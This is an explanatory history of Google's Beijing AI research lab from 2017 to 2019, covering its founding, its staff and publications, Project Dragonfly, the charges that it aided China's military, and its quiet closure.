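# Google AI China Center: Google's Beijing research lab, 2017 to 2019

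## Why Google opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017

The Google AI China Center was a small artificial-intelligence research group in Beijing and Google's first AI research centre in Asia. Fei-Fei Li, who would lead it, announced it on 13 December 2017 in *Opening the Google AI China Center*. Google later stated in a note above the post that it had disbanded the lab two years after the launch and does no AI research in China.

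The Beijing lab was small and short-lived, and there is little public record of its science. People remember it mainly for the arguments around it. Google had given up its Chinese search engine over censorship, but now it was hiring scientists in Beijing to work on AI, which the Chinese government had just made a national priority and was already using for surveillance. The lab also became part of later disputes over Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and over alleged help to China's military.

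### What Google kept in China after 2010

Google opened a Chinese search site, Google.cn, in January 2006 and agreed to censor some of its results. On 12 January 2010, Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* that hackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and seemed to be after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers got into only two accounts and did not see the text of any email. Separately, Google found that outsiders were routinely entering the accounts of dozens of rights advocates in several countries, probably through phishing or malicious software on the advocates' computers. Google said it would no longer censor Google.cn, even if that meant closing the site and perhaps Google's offices in China.

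On 22 March 2010 Google began sending visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Google wrote in *A new approach to China: an update* (2010) that Chinese officials had made clear that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". It also said that it intended to continue research and development in China and keep a sales team there.

Google lacked users in China, which had blocked Gmail and the Google Play app store (Feng, 2017, *Google Launches AI Lab in China*), but it still sold online advertising there, and Chinese phone makers built their handsets on its Android software. Taj Meadows, a Google spokesman, told The New York Times that the company had more than 600 employees in China, about as many as in 2010, and that roughly half were engineers working on products for the whole world (*Google, Looking to Tiptoe Back Into China, Announces A.I. Center*, 2017). The Beijing lab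 was therefore an addition to an office that had never closed.

### The Go match and the state plan

In 2017 Google openly courted the Chinese government. It released its Translate app to Chinese users in March. In May DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, held a five-day summit on the board game Go in the town of Wuzhen with the China Go Association and the Chinese government. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in front of Chinese officials. Reuters' *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game of Go* (2017) described the match as a major bridge-building exercise.

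Government censors blocked Google's online broadcast of the first game (Mcdonald, 2017, *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*). Chinese television did not cover it, and the short items in the Chinese press left out Google's name. People familiar with the company later told Bloomberg reporters Bergen and Ramli that AlphaGo's win had offended some senior officials and helped set off a state-funded push in AI.

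The week went better as a way of meeting scientists. Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, recalled the audience more vividly than the game, saying that "all the top computer science people in China had shown up" (Tucker, 2017, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*). At a forum on the summit's second day, Jia Li, who would become the Beijing lab's other leader, said that Google was looking for AI specialists for its engineering teams in Beijing and Shanghai. Google (2017) reported this on its Chinese-language blog nearly seven months before it announced the lab.

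Then, on 20 July, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China would draw level with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In the plan, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated into English in *Full Translation*, the State Council wrote that China lacked major original results in basic theory and had far too few top researchers. One of its remedies was to encourage foreign AI companies and research institutes to set up research centres in China.

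Google did so five months later, though it is uncertain whether the plan influenced its decision. Li mentioned the plan a week after the launch, in an interview for Xinhua's *Google AI chief scientist calls China an 'important country' for AI* (2017), but only as one of several signs that China was taking AI seriously, and by her account she had proposed the lab before the plan came out. Other parts of the plan matter more for what followed, because they showed where a foreign lab's results might end up. The State Council also wanted AI for policing, including video analysis and biometric identification, and it wanted civilian AI research to be used in national defence.

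### What Google announced

Li presented the lab at a Google developers' conference in Shanghai. The lab would do basic research on general methods, intended for publication rather than for a particular product. It would also fund AI conferences and workshops and work closely with Chinese researchers. Google already had similar groups in New York, Toronto, London and Zurich.

To explain why Google chose China, Li wrote that Chinese authors had contributed 43 percent of the content in the top 100 AI journals in 2015. She added that Chinese researchers had made up most of each winning team in the previous three years of the ImageNet Challenge, a contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. The organisers of a leading AI conference moved it when they noticed that its dates clashed with Chinese New Year.

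These figures suited a recruiting pitch, but they are rough. A share of journal content measures only volume, Li gave no source for the 43 percent, and "Chinese authors" may work outside China. The State Council gave a much less flattering assessment, complaining of a lack of original results. The two accounts can both be true, and a country with many able researchers but little original theory is a sensible place to open a basic-research lab.

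Fei-Fei Li was a large part of the pitch. Born in China, she was a professor at Stanford University, ran its AI laboratory and had started the ImageNet contest. She was also chief scientist for AI and machine learning at Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and software. Her former student Jia Li was head of research and development for AI at Google Cloud and had earlier led research at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. According to *Google Opens China AI Center* (Peng, 2017), Fei-Fei Li suggested the lab after starting at Google in January 2017, and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Google Cloud chief executive Diane Greene approved it.

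Both leaders came from the cloud business, but Fei-Fei Li told China Daily that the lab was "a corporate-level effort". In her Shanghai speech, translated in Pandaily's *Google Puts Female Scientists in Charge of New AI China Center*, she said the lab would work closely with Google Cloud, local teams and Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group. Much of the control stayed in the United States. When asked whether she would now work in China, Li said she would often fly back on business. Job candidates in China had to get a visa and travel to the United States for interviews.

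Google published neither a headcount nor a budget. Reuters' *Google launching artificial intelligence research center in China* (2017) described a small team inside the existing Beijing office, and China Daily described a small group of researchers supported by hundreds of Chinese engineers. Those engineers were presumably the ones Meadows had counted, and they already had other work. AFP's *Google opens AI centre in China as competition heats up* (2017) reported that Google's Chinese job board listed about a dozen openings in AI at the time, and Li wrote that she had already hired "some top experts". These accounts suggest that the lab had dozens of people at most.

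### Talent, TensorFlow and the market

Hiring is the best-supported of Google's motives. Li stated it in her post, and it fits what the rest of the industry was doing. Vanian (2017) pointed out in *Google Plans Big AI Push in China* that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were all opening labs wherever machine-learning specialists lived. Chinese companies were also opening labs abroad: Baidu had one in Silicon Valley, and Tencent had announced one in Seattle. A basic-research lab would also be useful to Google even if China never unblocked any of its products, because Google could use the methods anywhere. Chinese competitors also had the personal data of an enormous population. Google had little of that data because it was shut out of the Chinese internet, as AFP noted, so people were the main thing it could get from China.

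A second motive was to spread TensorFlow, Google's free, open-source software for building machine-learning models. Bergen and Ramli reported in the autumn of 2017 that Google was promoting it to build business ties in China. Within about a month, engineers from the United States had given at least three briefings in Beijing and Shanghai, two of them by invitation only, and the company had pitched the software to Alibaba and Tencent. As with other business software, developers come to rely on a free tool, and in time their employers pay for the service that goes with it.

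Google could not easily earn money from TensorFlow users in China, because they could not reach its paid cloud service without overseas servers or technical workarounds. Jiang Jun, an engineer at the food-delivery company Ele.me, said his team had modified TensorFlow's tools to stop them from trying to fetch files from Google's servers. He thought Google's interest in Chinese developers was "more pure" because there was so little money in it. Google said that it supported TensorFlow users everywhere and was not focusing on China. But according to China Daily, the TensorFlow team helped set up the Beijing lab. Google also announced a TensorFlow account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat at a Shanghai conference, which TechNode (2017) took as a sign that the company was cautiously trying to return to China.

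Many reporters saw the lab as a step towards returning to the Chinese market. The New York Times called it a small but symbolically significant step back towards China, and fDi Magazine's *Google investment boosts China's AI aspirations* attributed the decision largely to a wish to return to the market. The China Project's *Google 'tiptoes' back into China* (2017) noted that Pichai had spoken at the Chinese government's internet conference the week before, and supposed that this had helped. These are outsiders' inferences. Google did not give market access as a reason for the lab, and Pichai had told Bloomberg only that he was committed to engaging more in China and did not know what the answers were.

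Google seems to have opened the lab mainly to hire researchers who were worth having in any case, with the hope that some goodwill might follow. The lab would have been a weak bid for market entry, since the Chinese press had left out Google's name even when officials helped to host the company at Wuzhen. However, the disclosure of Project Dragonfly in August 2018 made the hope look more like a plan.

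### The dual-use objection

Early on, fDi Magazine asked whether Google was risking its intellectual property in a country known for pressing foreign firms to hand over technology. A Google spokesperson replied that protecting intellectual property was important to the company. Bill Bishop, who writes the Sinocism newsletter on China, raised an ethical objection shortly after the launch, asking how Google would ensure that China's security apparatus did not use any of its AI research.

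On 17 January 2018 MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, tried to answer him in *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement*. It considered the question in light of the previous year, when Chinese cities had installed facial-recognition systems that fed a national database and the authorities had brought data-driven policing to Xinjiang, the home region of the Uighur minority. MacroPolo did not expect Google to sell anything to the police. Google could refuse such sales, and outsiders could check whether it had. The company had seen members of Congress berate Yahoo's executives after Yahoo gave the authorities information about a Chinese journalist's email account and he went to jail, and had seen Cisco face years of lawsuits over its marketing to the Chinese government.

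Basic research is much harder to hold back because it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both civilian and military or policing purposes. The term had usually referred to particular goods and technologies. MacroPolo applied it to nearly any advance in neural networks, the pattern-recognising systems behind most recent AI, since an improvement that helps a program win at Go can also help a camera pick out faces in a crowded station. For example, SeetaTech, a Beijing start-up, used deep learning both to spot defects in factory products and to find faces in crowds for the public security authorities. AFP interviewed one of its founders when it covered the lab's opening.

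MacroPolo described two ways such knowledge spreads. The first is through people who change jobs. The founders of SenseTime, Face++, DeepGlint and Yitu, China's leading facial-recognition companies, had all done research at places such as Microsoft Research Asia, MIT or Google. The law forbids engineers to take confidential files when they leave, but someone who has solved a basic problem in one job can solve it again in the next without those files. The second is open publication, which makes a result from Berkeley available in Beijing as soon as it is online. MacroPolo concluded that Google could build a firewall around the lab, but that it would be permeable.

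The argument is convincing about research in general but weaker about this lab. If the knowledge spreads through published papers, a Google paper from Zurich is as useful to a Chinese camera maker as one from Beijing, and the objection is to open science. The lab's location matters only if the knowledge spreads through people changing jobs. Techdirt's *What Are The Ethical Issues Of Google -- Or Anyone Else* (2018) argued that local companies would try to hire the lab's staff, whose knowledge could then pass to government departments. It acknowledged that Chinese researchers in America or Europe might also go home, but argued that they faced higher barriers, which was a reason to expand Google's labs elsewhere instead. MacroPolo's list of founders partly answers this, since some of the American-run labs on it were in America and the barriers had not stopped the founders who came from them.

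MacroPolo also made the case for going ahead. It wrote that most Chinese researchers are just researchers, and that treating everyone of Chinese origin as a channel to the security services would be illegal and unreasonable. Faster research could bring self-driving cars and new drugs sooner, and might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, although the people saved could not be identified. MacroPolo also argued that China's own experts and security agencies already had the tools for a comprehensive surveillance state, whatever Google did.

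That last point lowers the estimate of both the harm and the good the lab could do. If China had enough talent to build its surveillance without Google, it also had enough to work on cars and medicines, and a few dozen researchers would not have changed either outcome by much. Neither MacroPolo nor Techdirt had any of the lab's research to examine, because the lab was only weeks old and still hiring.

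## 2018: the lab at work, Project Dragonfly and the loss of its leaders

### What the lab published

Fei-Fei Li had promised that the Beijing lab would publish its own work, but it is hard to find a paper from 2018 or 2019 that certainly came from it. Google's researchers often list only the company as their affiliation, so the lab may have published papers that can't be distinguished from the far larger output of Google's other offices.

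On its Chinese-language blog, Google (2018) introduced Jingtao Wang, a speaker at a September event in Shanghai, as a senior research scientist at the Google AI China Center. He came from the University of Pittsburgh, where he studied how people read and learn with phones and other small devices. Wang wrote on his university page that he had joined Google in May 2018 and was looking for research interns.

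Jingtao Wang's Google Research staff profile lists three conference papers from 2018. The first describes a speed-reading program for smartwatches that flashes a message a little at a time and uses a camera to check whether the wearer is paying attention. Readers understood 57.5 percent of the text with it and 23.9 percent with the ordinary version. For the second paper, Wang and a colleague tracked 25 people's eye movements and scrolling on their phones to estimate how well they understood what they read. The third covers a three-week trial with 28 students taking online courses. A program monitored their faces and physiological signals to detect difficulty and then chose what they should review, which raised their gains in weekly tests by 21.8 percent on average.

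Wang had only just arrived at Google, so these studies probably began in Pittsburgh. So may have a 2019 paper he wrote with his co-author from the online-course trial, on judging viewers' emotions from their faces and pulses while they watch advertisements on a phone. These papers also have the most obvious dual use, since software that infers attention and emotion through a camera could interest the police as well as advertisers. If the work was done before Wang joined, the lab hired someone who already had that knowledge rather than creating it.

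An exhibition about Chinese writing is more likely to have come from the Beijing lab. *Living Jiagu* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a wall-sized display that used machine learning to teach Chinese characters through their ancestors, the pictures people carved on bones some 3,000 years ago. More than a thousand people tried it, and the response was positive. Wang co-wrote the paper and worked on a related one about teaching the same material on the web. The subject and date fit a team in Beijing, but Google Research does not give the authors' locations, and both papers came out after Google had disbanded the lab.

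None of this looks much like the basic research Google had announced. Wang's papers are about applications, mostly in education, and test particular programs on small groups of users. But he was one researcher, and colleagues whose names Google never published may have been working on general methods. There is too little evidence to tell what most of the lab's scientists did or whether the lab did good science.

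### Tsinghua and the Shanghai forum

In late June 2018, Google and Tsinghua, one of China's leading universities, held a two-day AI symposium in Beijing with 22 speakers and about 400 attendees. Fei-Fei Li spoke there as head of the lab. Tsinghua also announced a new Institute for Artificial Intelligence at the symposium, according to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018). The institute would focus on fundamental theory, and Tsinghua's president, Qiu Yong, told the audience that AI still needed a theoretical framework.

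Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, joined Tsinghua's advisory committee on computer science at the same time. He said he wanted to promote exchanges between Google and China. The committee was part of the university, not the new institute. VentureBeat reported that the institute would work closely with Google. Synced named Tencent and the search company Sogou among its other partners and listed core algorithms and new kinds of AI hardware as the subjects, but did not mention a budget or a specific joint project with Google. It also reported that the Beijing lab was expanding its partnerships with Peking University and the University of Science and Technology of China, but gave no details.

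These were ordinary academic ties for a large technology company, and Google did not hide them. They drew more attention in 2019, when critics accused the company of helping China's military.

On 18 September Google held a half-day forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and more than 1,000 people came. Most of the talks were about uses of AI, and many of the examples relied on TensorFlow. The food-delivery and reviews company Meituan-Dianping used it to sort hundreds of millions of pictures that merchants had uploaded. Thorough Images, a Chinese firm, had used it to build a system for diagnosing stomach cancer and was integrating the system into the work of several hospitals, including the Chinese army's 301 Hospital in Beijing. There is nothing sinister in this medical use, but it shows how freely available software can reach a military institution without any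 decision by Google.

Wang was the only speaker Google introduced as a member of the Beijing lab. He joined a closing discussion on the responsible development of AI with Jay Yagnik, a Google vice-president, and two Chinese professors. Google's other AI projects in China that year were also a kind of outreach. In July it released a drawing game on WeChat in which a neural network guesses what the player is sketching, and in September it opened its free machine-learning course to Chinese developers. Google did not credit the lab with either project.

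Google was still courting Chinese researchers as relations between the US and China worsened. According to Dai's *Google shrugs off trade war at Shanghai AI event*, Google regarded cooperation with China on AI talent as key, even though China still blocked the company's free app for viewing art.

### Project Maven and the AI principles

In Shanghai, Yagnik told the audience how Google's new AI principles would guide its work. Google had published them in June 2018, after a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google had taken on the work under a contract in 2017. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel it, arguing that the company should stay out of the business of war. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

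The principles, published a week later, barred Google from building technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The staff had won a written standard, and within two months some of them were citing it to challenge the company over China.

### Project Dragonfly

In early August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing a search app for Android phones in China, under the code name Dragonfly. Work had begun in the spring of 2017, several months before Google announced the Beijing lab. The app would have removed results that the Chinese government considers sensitive, including material on political dissidents, free speech, democracy, human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project.

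Google had censored its old Chinese search site too, but Dragonfly also raised a privacy problem. Reporters wrote in September that a prototype linked each search to the user's phone number. Google would also have had to store customer data in mainland China, where the security agencies could access it. The police could then have used the search records to identify people who had looked for banned material.

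Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist who worked on the accuracy of Google's search results, raised concerns with his managers soon after the disclosure. He resigned, and his last day was 31 August. He told The Intercept that the plan broke the human-rights clause in the AI principles, and he objected to both the censorship and the storage of data in China. He wrote in his resignation letter that if Google gave in to China's demands in return for market access, other governments would use that to press their own demands.

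Poulson had not known about Dragonfly, but his job included analysing search queries from different countries, and Google could have used his work in the Chinese app without telling him. More than 1,400 employees, less than 2 percent of the workforce, made a similar complaint in a letter that condemned the project's secrecy. They asked for an ombudsman to assess the ethical issues and wrote that "Google employees need to know what we're building". Poulson believed that only about five people had resigned over the project and was surprised there were not more.

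Management said very little at first. Google cut off employees' access to documents about the search engine, and after leaks from a staff meeting it stopped remote workers from watching such meetings on their own computers. Pichai declined to appear before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September, and six weeks after the disclosure the company had still not publicly addressed the concerns.

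Pichai made the case for the project in October at a conference in San Francisco. He called it an experiment to find out what a Google search engine in China would look like. He argued that Google's mission was to provide information to everyone, and that China had about a fifth of the world's people. He said that the app could answer more than 99 percent of queries, and that in many areas it would give people better information than they already had. For example, he said, people in China searching for cancer treatments could end up with fake ones.

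The argument has some force, because a Chinese user with a sick relative might well be better off with a censored Google than with none. But the 99 percent figure gives every query equal weight. Most searches are about shopping, health or the weather, which a censor has no reason to block. The searches that Dragonfly's critics cared about would have been among those blocked. The figure also doesn't address the objection about storing personal data, since harmless and dangerous searches would both have been stored.

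On 11 December Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had no plans at that time to launch a search service in China. He did not rule one out, and said Google had a duty to explore ways to give people access to information.

By then Dragonfly had lost an important source of data. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to the Chinese search engine Baidu. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying those searches to learn what people in China looked for and which results the app would have to block. When Google's privacy staff found out, they objected, and the company stopped the practice. A week after the hearing, Caixin Global (2018) relayed an American report that Google had effectively ended the project.

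Seven months later, on 16 July 2019, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice-president of public policy, told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. *Google Says China Search Engine Plan 'Terminated'* (Walsh, 2019) cited BuzzFeed News as reporting that this was the first public confirmation. A Google spokesperson added that the company was not pursuing a search engine for China in any form. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed. The dispute over 265.com did direct practical damage to the project. The privacy staff had learned how the engineers were using the site's data only from press reports based on leaks.

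### Whether the lab was involved

The Beijing lab and Dragonfly appear to have been separate projects, and no published account seems to mention anyone from the lab working on the search app. Google had started Dragonfly as a secret product before the lab existed, whereas the lab was a public research group that hoped to recruit scientists under its own name.

Critics nonetheless saw the lab and Dragonfly as parts of a single return to China. In June, before anyone outside Google knew about the search app, Synced had already called the lab a step towards that return. Dragonfly shows that Google was preparing to re-enter the Chinese market when it opened the lab, though not that it opened the lab to win over Chinese officials. Because of those preparations, Google had more use for official goodwill than it had let on.

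Poulson's case also suggests that the projects could not be kept fully separate. He had worked on general search in North America, yet he could not be sure that Google had kept his work out of Dragonfly. A scientist in Beijing who published a better method for handling Chinese text would have had no more control over who used it, inside or outside Google.

### The departures of Fei-Fei Li and Jia Li

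The lab lost both its leaders in the months after the disclosure. At the end of May the press had published leaked emails in which Fei-Fei Li warned colleagues of a possible media backlash over Project Maven, and by late June there were rumours that she would leave. She responded at the Tsinghua symposium, where Synced quoted her as saying "I will not leave Google," though she added that she would return to Stanford in September. Google explained that she would have less time for the company when her sabbatical from the university ended.

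In September Google announced that she would return to Stanford but stay on as an adviser to Google Cloud. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, would take over Google Cloud's AI work, but his appointment did not give the Beijing lab a new head.

Jia Li left in November. She told Synced by text message that she was going to work full-time at Stanford on AI in healthcare, where she wanted to "do something with real world impact". Google confirmed her departure the next day. In Synced's *Head of R&D Jia Li Leaves Google Cloud AI*, she said she would work at a Stanford centre for research on clinical care, but Zhao, a technology reporter in Beijing, named Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging instead. Neither woman gave Dragonfly or Project Maven as a reason for leaving.

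Fei-Fei Li's move was planned before Dragonfly became public, so there is little reason to see it as a protest. But the timing was bad for the lab, because Google had relied heavily on her and Jia Li in its appeal to Chinese scientists, and both had left within a year of the launch. When Jia Li's departure became public, Synced and Zhao both reported that there was no word of a successor.

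## 2019: the charge of helping China's military, and the lab's end

### Dunford's testimony

The Beijing lab began 2019 with both its founding leaders gone. Within three months, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior officer in the US armed forces, had accused Google of helping the Chinese army. He had been making a similar complaint for some time. According to Schogol (2019), in *Dunford*, he told a security forum in Canada in November 2018 that sharing intellectual property with the Chinese was "synonymous" with sharing it with their military. He said he had a hard time with companies that did this and then would not work for the US military.

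The better-known exchange was on 14 March 2019, at a Senate hearing on the defence budget. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, had written in his testimony that some American companies had ethical qualms about Pentagon work but still worked with China. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked what he meant, and Shanahan named Google. Shanahan said that state-owned enterprises made up $5 trillion of China's economy and that civilian technology reached its military through "a direct pipeline" (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2019). He twice declined to agree with Hawley that Google had refused to work with the Pentagon. Google had said only that it would not continue certain contracts.

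Hawley then noticed Dunford nodding and invited him to speak. Dunford said that Google's work in China was "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military". A few sentences later he said that "indirect" might not fully describe it: "It's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military." Hawley did not ask what made it direct, and Dunford named no project, product or paper. Neither he nor Shanahan mentioned the Beijing lab in the exchange. Schogol pointed out that Google had opened an AI centre in Beijing while pulling out of Project Maven. Senator Hawley's office (2019) published the exchange the same day under a headline that mentioned the "direct benefit" but not the "indirect" one.

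Dunford sounded more careful a week later at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* quoted him saying that American companies' AI work with China would help an authoritarian government control its people and let its military exploit American technology. He said he was looking at "the second and third order effects" of doing business there. This worry about knowledge spreading is much easier to defend than a claim that Google was supplying the army.

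By then President Trump had taken up the blunter version of the charge, writing on Twitter, "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U ..." Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military but was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. This did not really answer Dunford's complaint, because an army can benefit from a company's research without working with the company.

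Pichai went to Washington on 27 March to see Dunford. He also met Trump, though the meeting was not on the president's daily schedule (Fortune, 2019). Trump said afterwards that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. military, not the Chinese Military". Senator Hawley was not satisfied, and in a letter dated 28 March, which his office released, he asked Pichai to explain to the public what Google did in China and whom it benefited.

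Elsa Kania studied Chinese military innovation at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. That month she told IEEE Spectrum that open sources did not seem to contain definitive evidence that Google's activities in China had directly benefited Chinese military technology. But she thought there was a real risk that this could happen through technology transfer and the training of Chinese researchers. Some of Google's current and potential partners, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities, took part in military-civil fusion, the state policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. She said other American companies and universities in China ran the same risks.

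### Thiel's accusation and the Treasury's answer

The dispute resumed in July, when the investor Peter Thiel attacked Google in a speech in Washington. He called its conduct "seemingly treasonous" and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), criticised it for working with China and trying to take its search engine back there while letting its Pentagon contract lapse. On 16 July, the day Google told the Senate that it had terminated Project Dragonfly, Trump relayed Thiel's charge and promised his administration would "take a look". Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that Google called the allegations baseless and questioned Thiel's motives.

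Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data-mining company Palantir with Thiel and others, supported him on television, saying, "Everything in China is the government." Axios' *Thiel's Google charge opens new line of attack on tech* (2019) noted that this reasoning makes every Chinese citizen essentially a government spy. It also quoted Robert Spalding, a former strategy official in Trump's White House, who thought that China relied less on infiltration than on using the free market to its advantage.

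The administration looked at Google only briefly. Its interest came partly from the 2017 announcement of the Beijing lab, according to Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* (2019). On 24 July the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that he and Trump had done "diligence" and knew of no area where Google was working with the Chinese government in a way that raised concerns.

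Mnuchin's answer helped Google, but it is weak evidence because he seems to have relied largely on asking Google. Law & Crime quoted him as saying that he and Trump had spoken to Pichai that week, and that Google had assured them its only work in China was "some very minimal open source work". He had found no evidence against Google, but he described no other inquiry. Two days later Trump tweeted again. Gulf Times' *Trump warns Google* reports that he offered no evidence of a problem but said his administration would find one if it existed.

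In a letter of 29 July published by Senator Rubio's office (2019), senators also demanded that Google explain its plan to make a smart speaker with the Chinese company Huawei. Their other grievances included the "artificial intelligence center in Beijing", which they said Google had opened while the Chinese government was using AI to oppress racial and religious minorities.

### Did a Beijing lab arm a rival?

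Three days after that letter, Thiel set out his case in The New York Times, with the lab at its centre. The argument in Thiel (2019), in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, goes roughly like this:

1. AI is a military technology.
2. Under military-civil fusion, anyone who does research in China must share it with the army.
3. Google does AI research in Beijing, so it is giving military technology to a rival.

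Thiel defended the claim about AI by arguing that the software that matters to an army is fairly mundane, not science fiction. It recognises images and analyses data, he wrote, which helps an army gather intelligence or break into computer networks. That is plausible, and Project Maven was an example. But he also called AI "dual use" and granted that it has civilian uses, so his premise can only mean that armies are among those who find AI useful. His comparison with nuclear fission exaggerates even that military usefulness. He predicted that generals would be the first to use the new machine-learning tools, but Google was already using machine learning to sort people's photographs and run voice assistants.

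Thiel's account of military-civil fusion is the weakest part of his argument. He wrote that Xi Jinping had added the principle to the Communist Party's constitution in 2017 and that it requires "all research done in China" to go to the People's Liberation Army. The party did add it that October, in a list of national development strategies that also includes rural revitalisation and sustainable development. That passage does not order anyone to share research, and the constitution is a charter for the party's members and organisations, not a statute for foreign companies.

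Chinese law gives him somewhat better support. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, also from 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Officials could use it to press a lab's staff for something specific, but that is much narrower than a standing duty to give the army everything. Kania described military-civil fusion as a strategy to mobilise China's technology companies for military innovation. A government that already received all civilian research would have little need for such a strategy.

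Thiel also quoted a more careful version of the point from Ash Carter, Barack Obama's last defence secretary, who said that people working in China "don't know whether you're working on a project for the military or not". That uncertainty is a real reason for caution, even without a legal mandate. Thiel moved closer to this position in April 2021, when he said he had asked employees in Google's AI division whether China was using their technology in Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding Uighurs in camps. He said they answered that they didn't really know and didn't ask (Fortune, 2021). This is one critic's recollection, but nobody at a lab that publishes its methods could have given a much better answer.

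Even a strict duty to share research would add little for a lab that meant to publish its work. The Chinese army could also download TensorFlow, which the Pentagon used in Project Maven, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon*. That leaves unpublished know-how and trained people, but Thiel gave no example of either reaching the army. He opened his article with DeepMind and its Go-playing program, but DeepMind did its research mainly in London.

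The evidence supports a modest version of the charge, that Google probably added slightly to the pool of talent the Chinese military could draw on by employing and training researchers in Beijing. It does not show that Google armed anyone. Thiel and Dunford did have a fair complaint about the imbalance, because Google's employees had been able to stop the company's work on Project Maven, while no researcher in Beijing could have stopped the Chinese army from using a result.

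Jack Poulson, the scientist who had resigned over Dragonfly, rejected the choice between the two armies. He told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that Thiel had framed his statement as a warning about China but implied that technology workers should serve the US military instead. Poulson said civilians have a right not to contribute to any weapons system. This is a good answer to the accusation of disloyalty, but it doesn't settle whether the lab was a good idea, since someone who refuses to help any army would also want to know where the lab's results went.

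Google's supporters could also point to Thiel's business interests. He sat on the board of Facebook, which competed with Google for advertising, and Palantir sold software to government agencies. He had also complained for years that Google was a monopoly. These are reasons to check his claims carefully, but his claim about the party constitution fails regardless of his motives, and Carter's warning is equally valid whoever repeats it.

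### When the lab closed

Thiel wrote about the lab in the present tense. It may already have been winding down.

In November 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the military use of AI. He said that many of Google's peers had significant AI operations in China, but that Google had chosen "to scope our operations in China very carefully". He described its work there as "advertising and work supporting an open source platform". Roll Call did not report which platform he meant, but it could have been TensorFlow or Android.

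If Walker's list was complete, the lab had stopped its research by then, less than two years after the launch. Mnuchin had passed on much the same description in July, so the research may have stopped even earlier, but Walker's statement is better evidence because he was a senior executive answering such criticism. Mnuchin was speaking loosely in a television interview, and someone at Google might have counted a small lab's published code as open-source work.

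After a congressional hearing in July 2020, Representative Ken Buck sent Google written questions about encryption, user data and AI in China. Google (2020) replied that its presence in mainland China was "very limited and carefully scoped", and that it had no data centres there and did not offer Search, Gmail, YouTube or its Pixel phone. Google did not mention the lab in these replies, but Buck had not asked about research.

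Pichai told Congress in May 2021 that Google had closed the lab, according to Klon Kitchen and Bill Drexel of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In *Pull US AI Research Out of China*, published in Defense One that August, they cautioned that there had been no confirmation beyond Pichai's assurance. Google wrote in an undated note above Li's 2017 announcement that the lab was "disbanded two years later".

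These accounts disagree about when the lab closed. Kitchen and Drexel wrote that it had operated for "nearly three years", which would put its end in the second half of 2020, while Google's note puts it around the end of 2019. Google's date is more likely to be right, because Kitchen and Drexel gave neither a closing date nor a source for their figure, and Walker's description from November 2019 fits the note. That description would have been seriously misleading if the lab had run for almost another year. The lab therefore probably closed in 2019, perhaps before its second anniversary in December.

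"Disbanded" also doesn't necessarily mean that everyone lost their jobs. The lab was a team inside an office that stayed open, so Google could have moved its researchers to other work in Beijing or elsewhere. In the note, Google doesn't explain the decision or say what happened to the researchers.

Closing the lab quietly brought Google little political relief. In April 2023, more than three years after the likely closure, Senator Schmitt's office (2023) was still criticising the company for leaving Project Maven "while operating an A.I. research center in Beijing".

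### Why it closed

Political pressure is the explanation with the most evidence, though all of that evidence is circumstantial. Over five months in 2019, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the president, several senators and a well-known investor all attacked Google over China, and the Treasury looked into the company partly because of the lab. Google also stood to gain work from the Pentagon. At the November conference, Walker said the company was "eager to do more" defence work and was seeking further certifications to handle classified data, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*. The lab had a few dozen researchers at most, so Google could easily give it up to help win that work.

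Walker instead traced Google's caution in China to hackers' theft of its intellectual property, which the company had disclosed in 2010. "We learned a lot from that experience," he said. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Google opened the lab seven years after the theft. Something else must have changed between 2017 and 2019, and the hostility in Washington is the most visible candidate.

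The departures of Fei-Fei Li and Jia Li probably also contributed to the lab's closure. Without a well-known leader, the lab would have had fewer defenders inside Google when it became a liability. This link is an inference, though the departures themselves are well documented.

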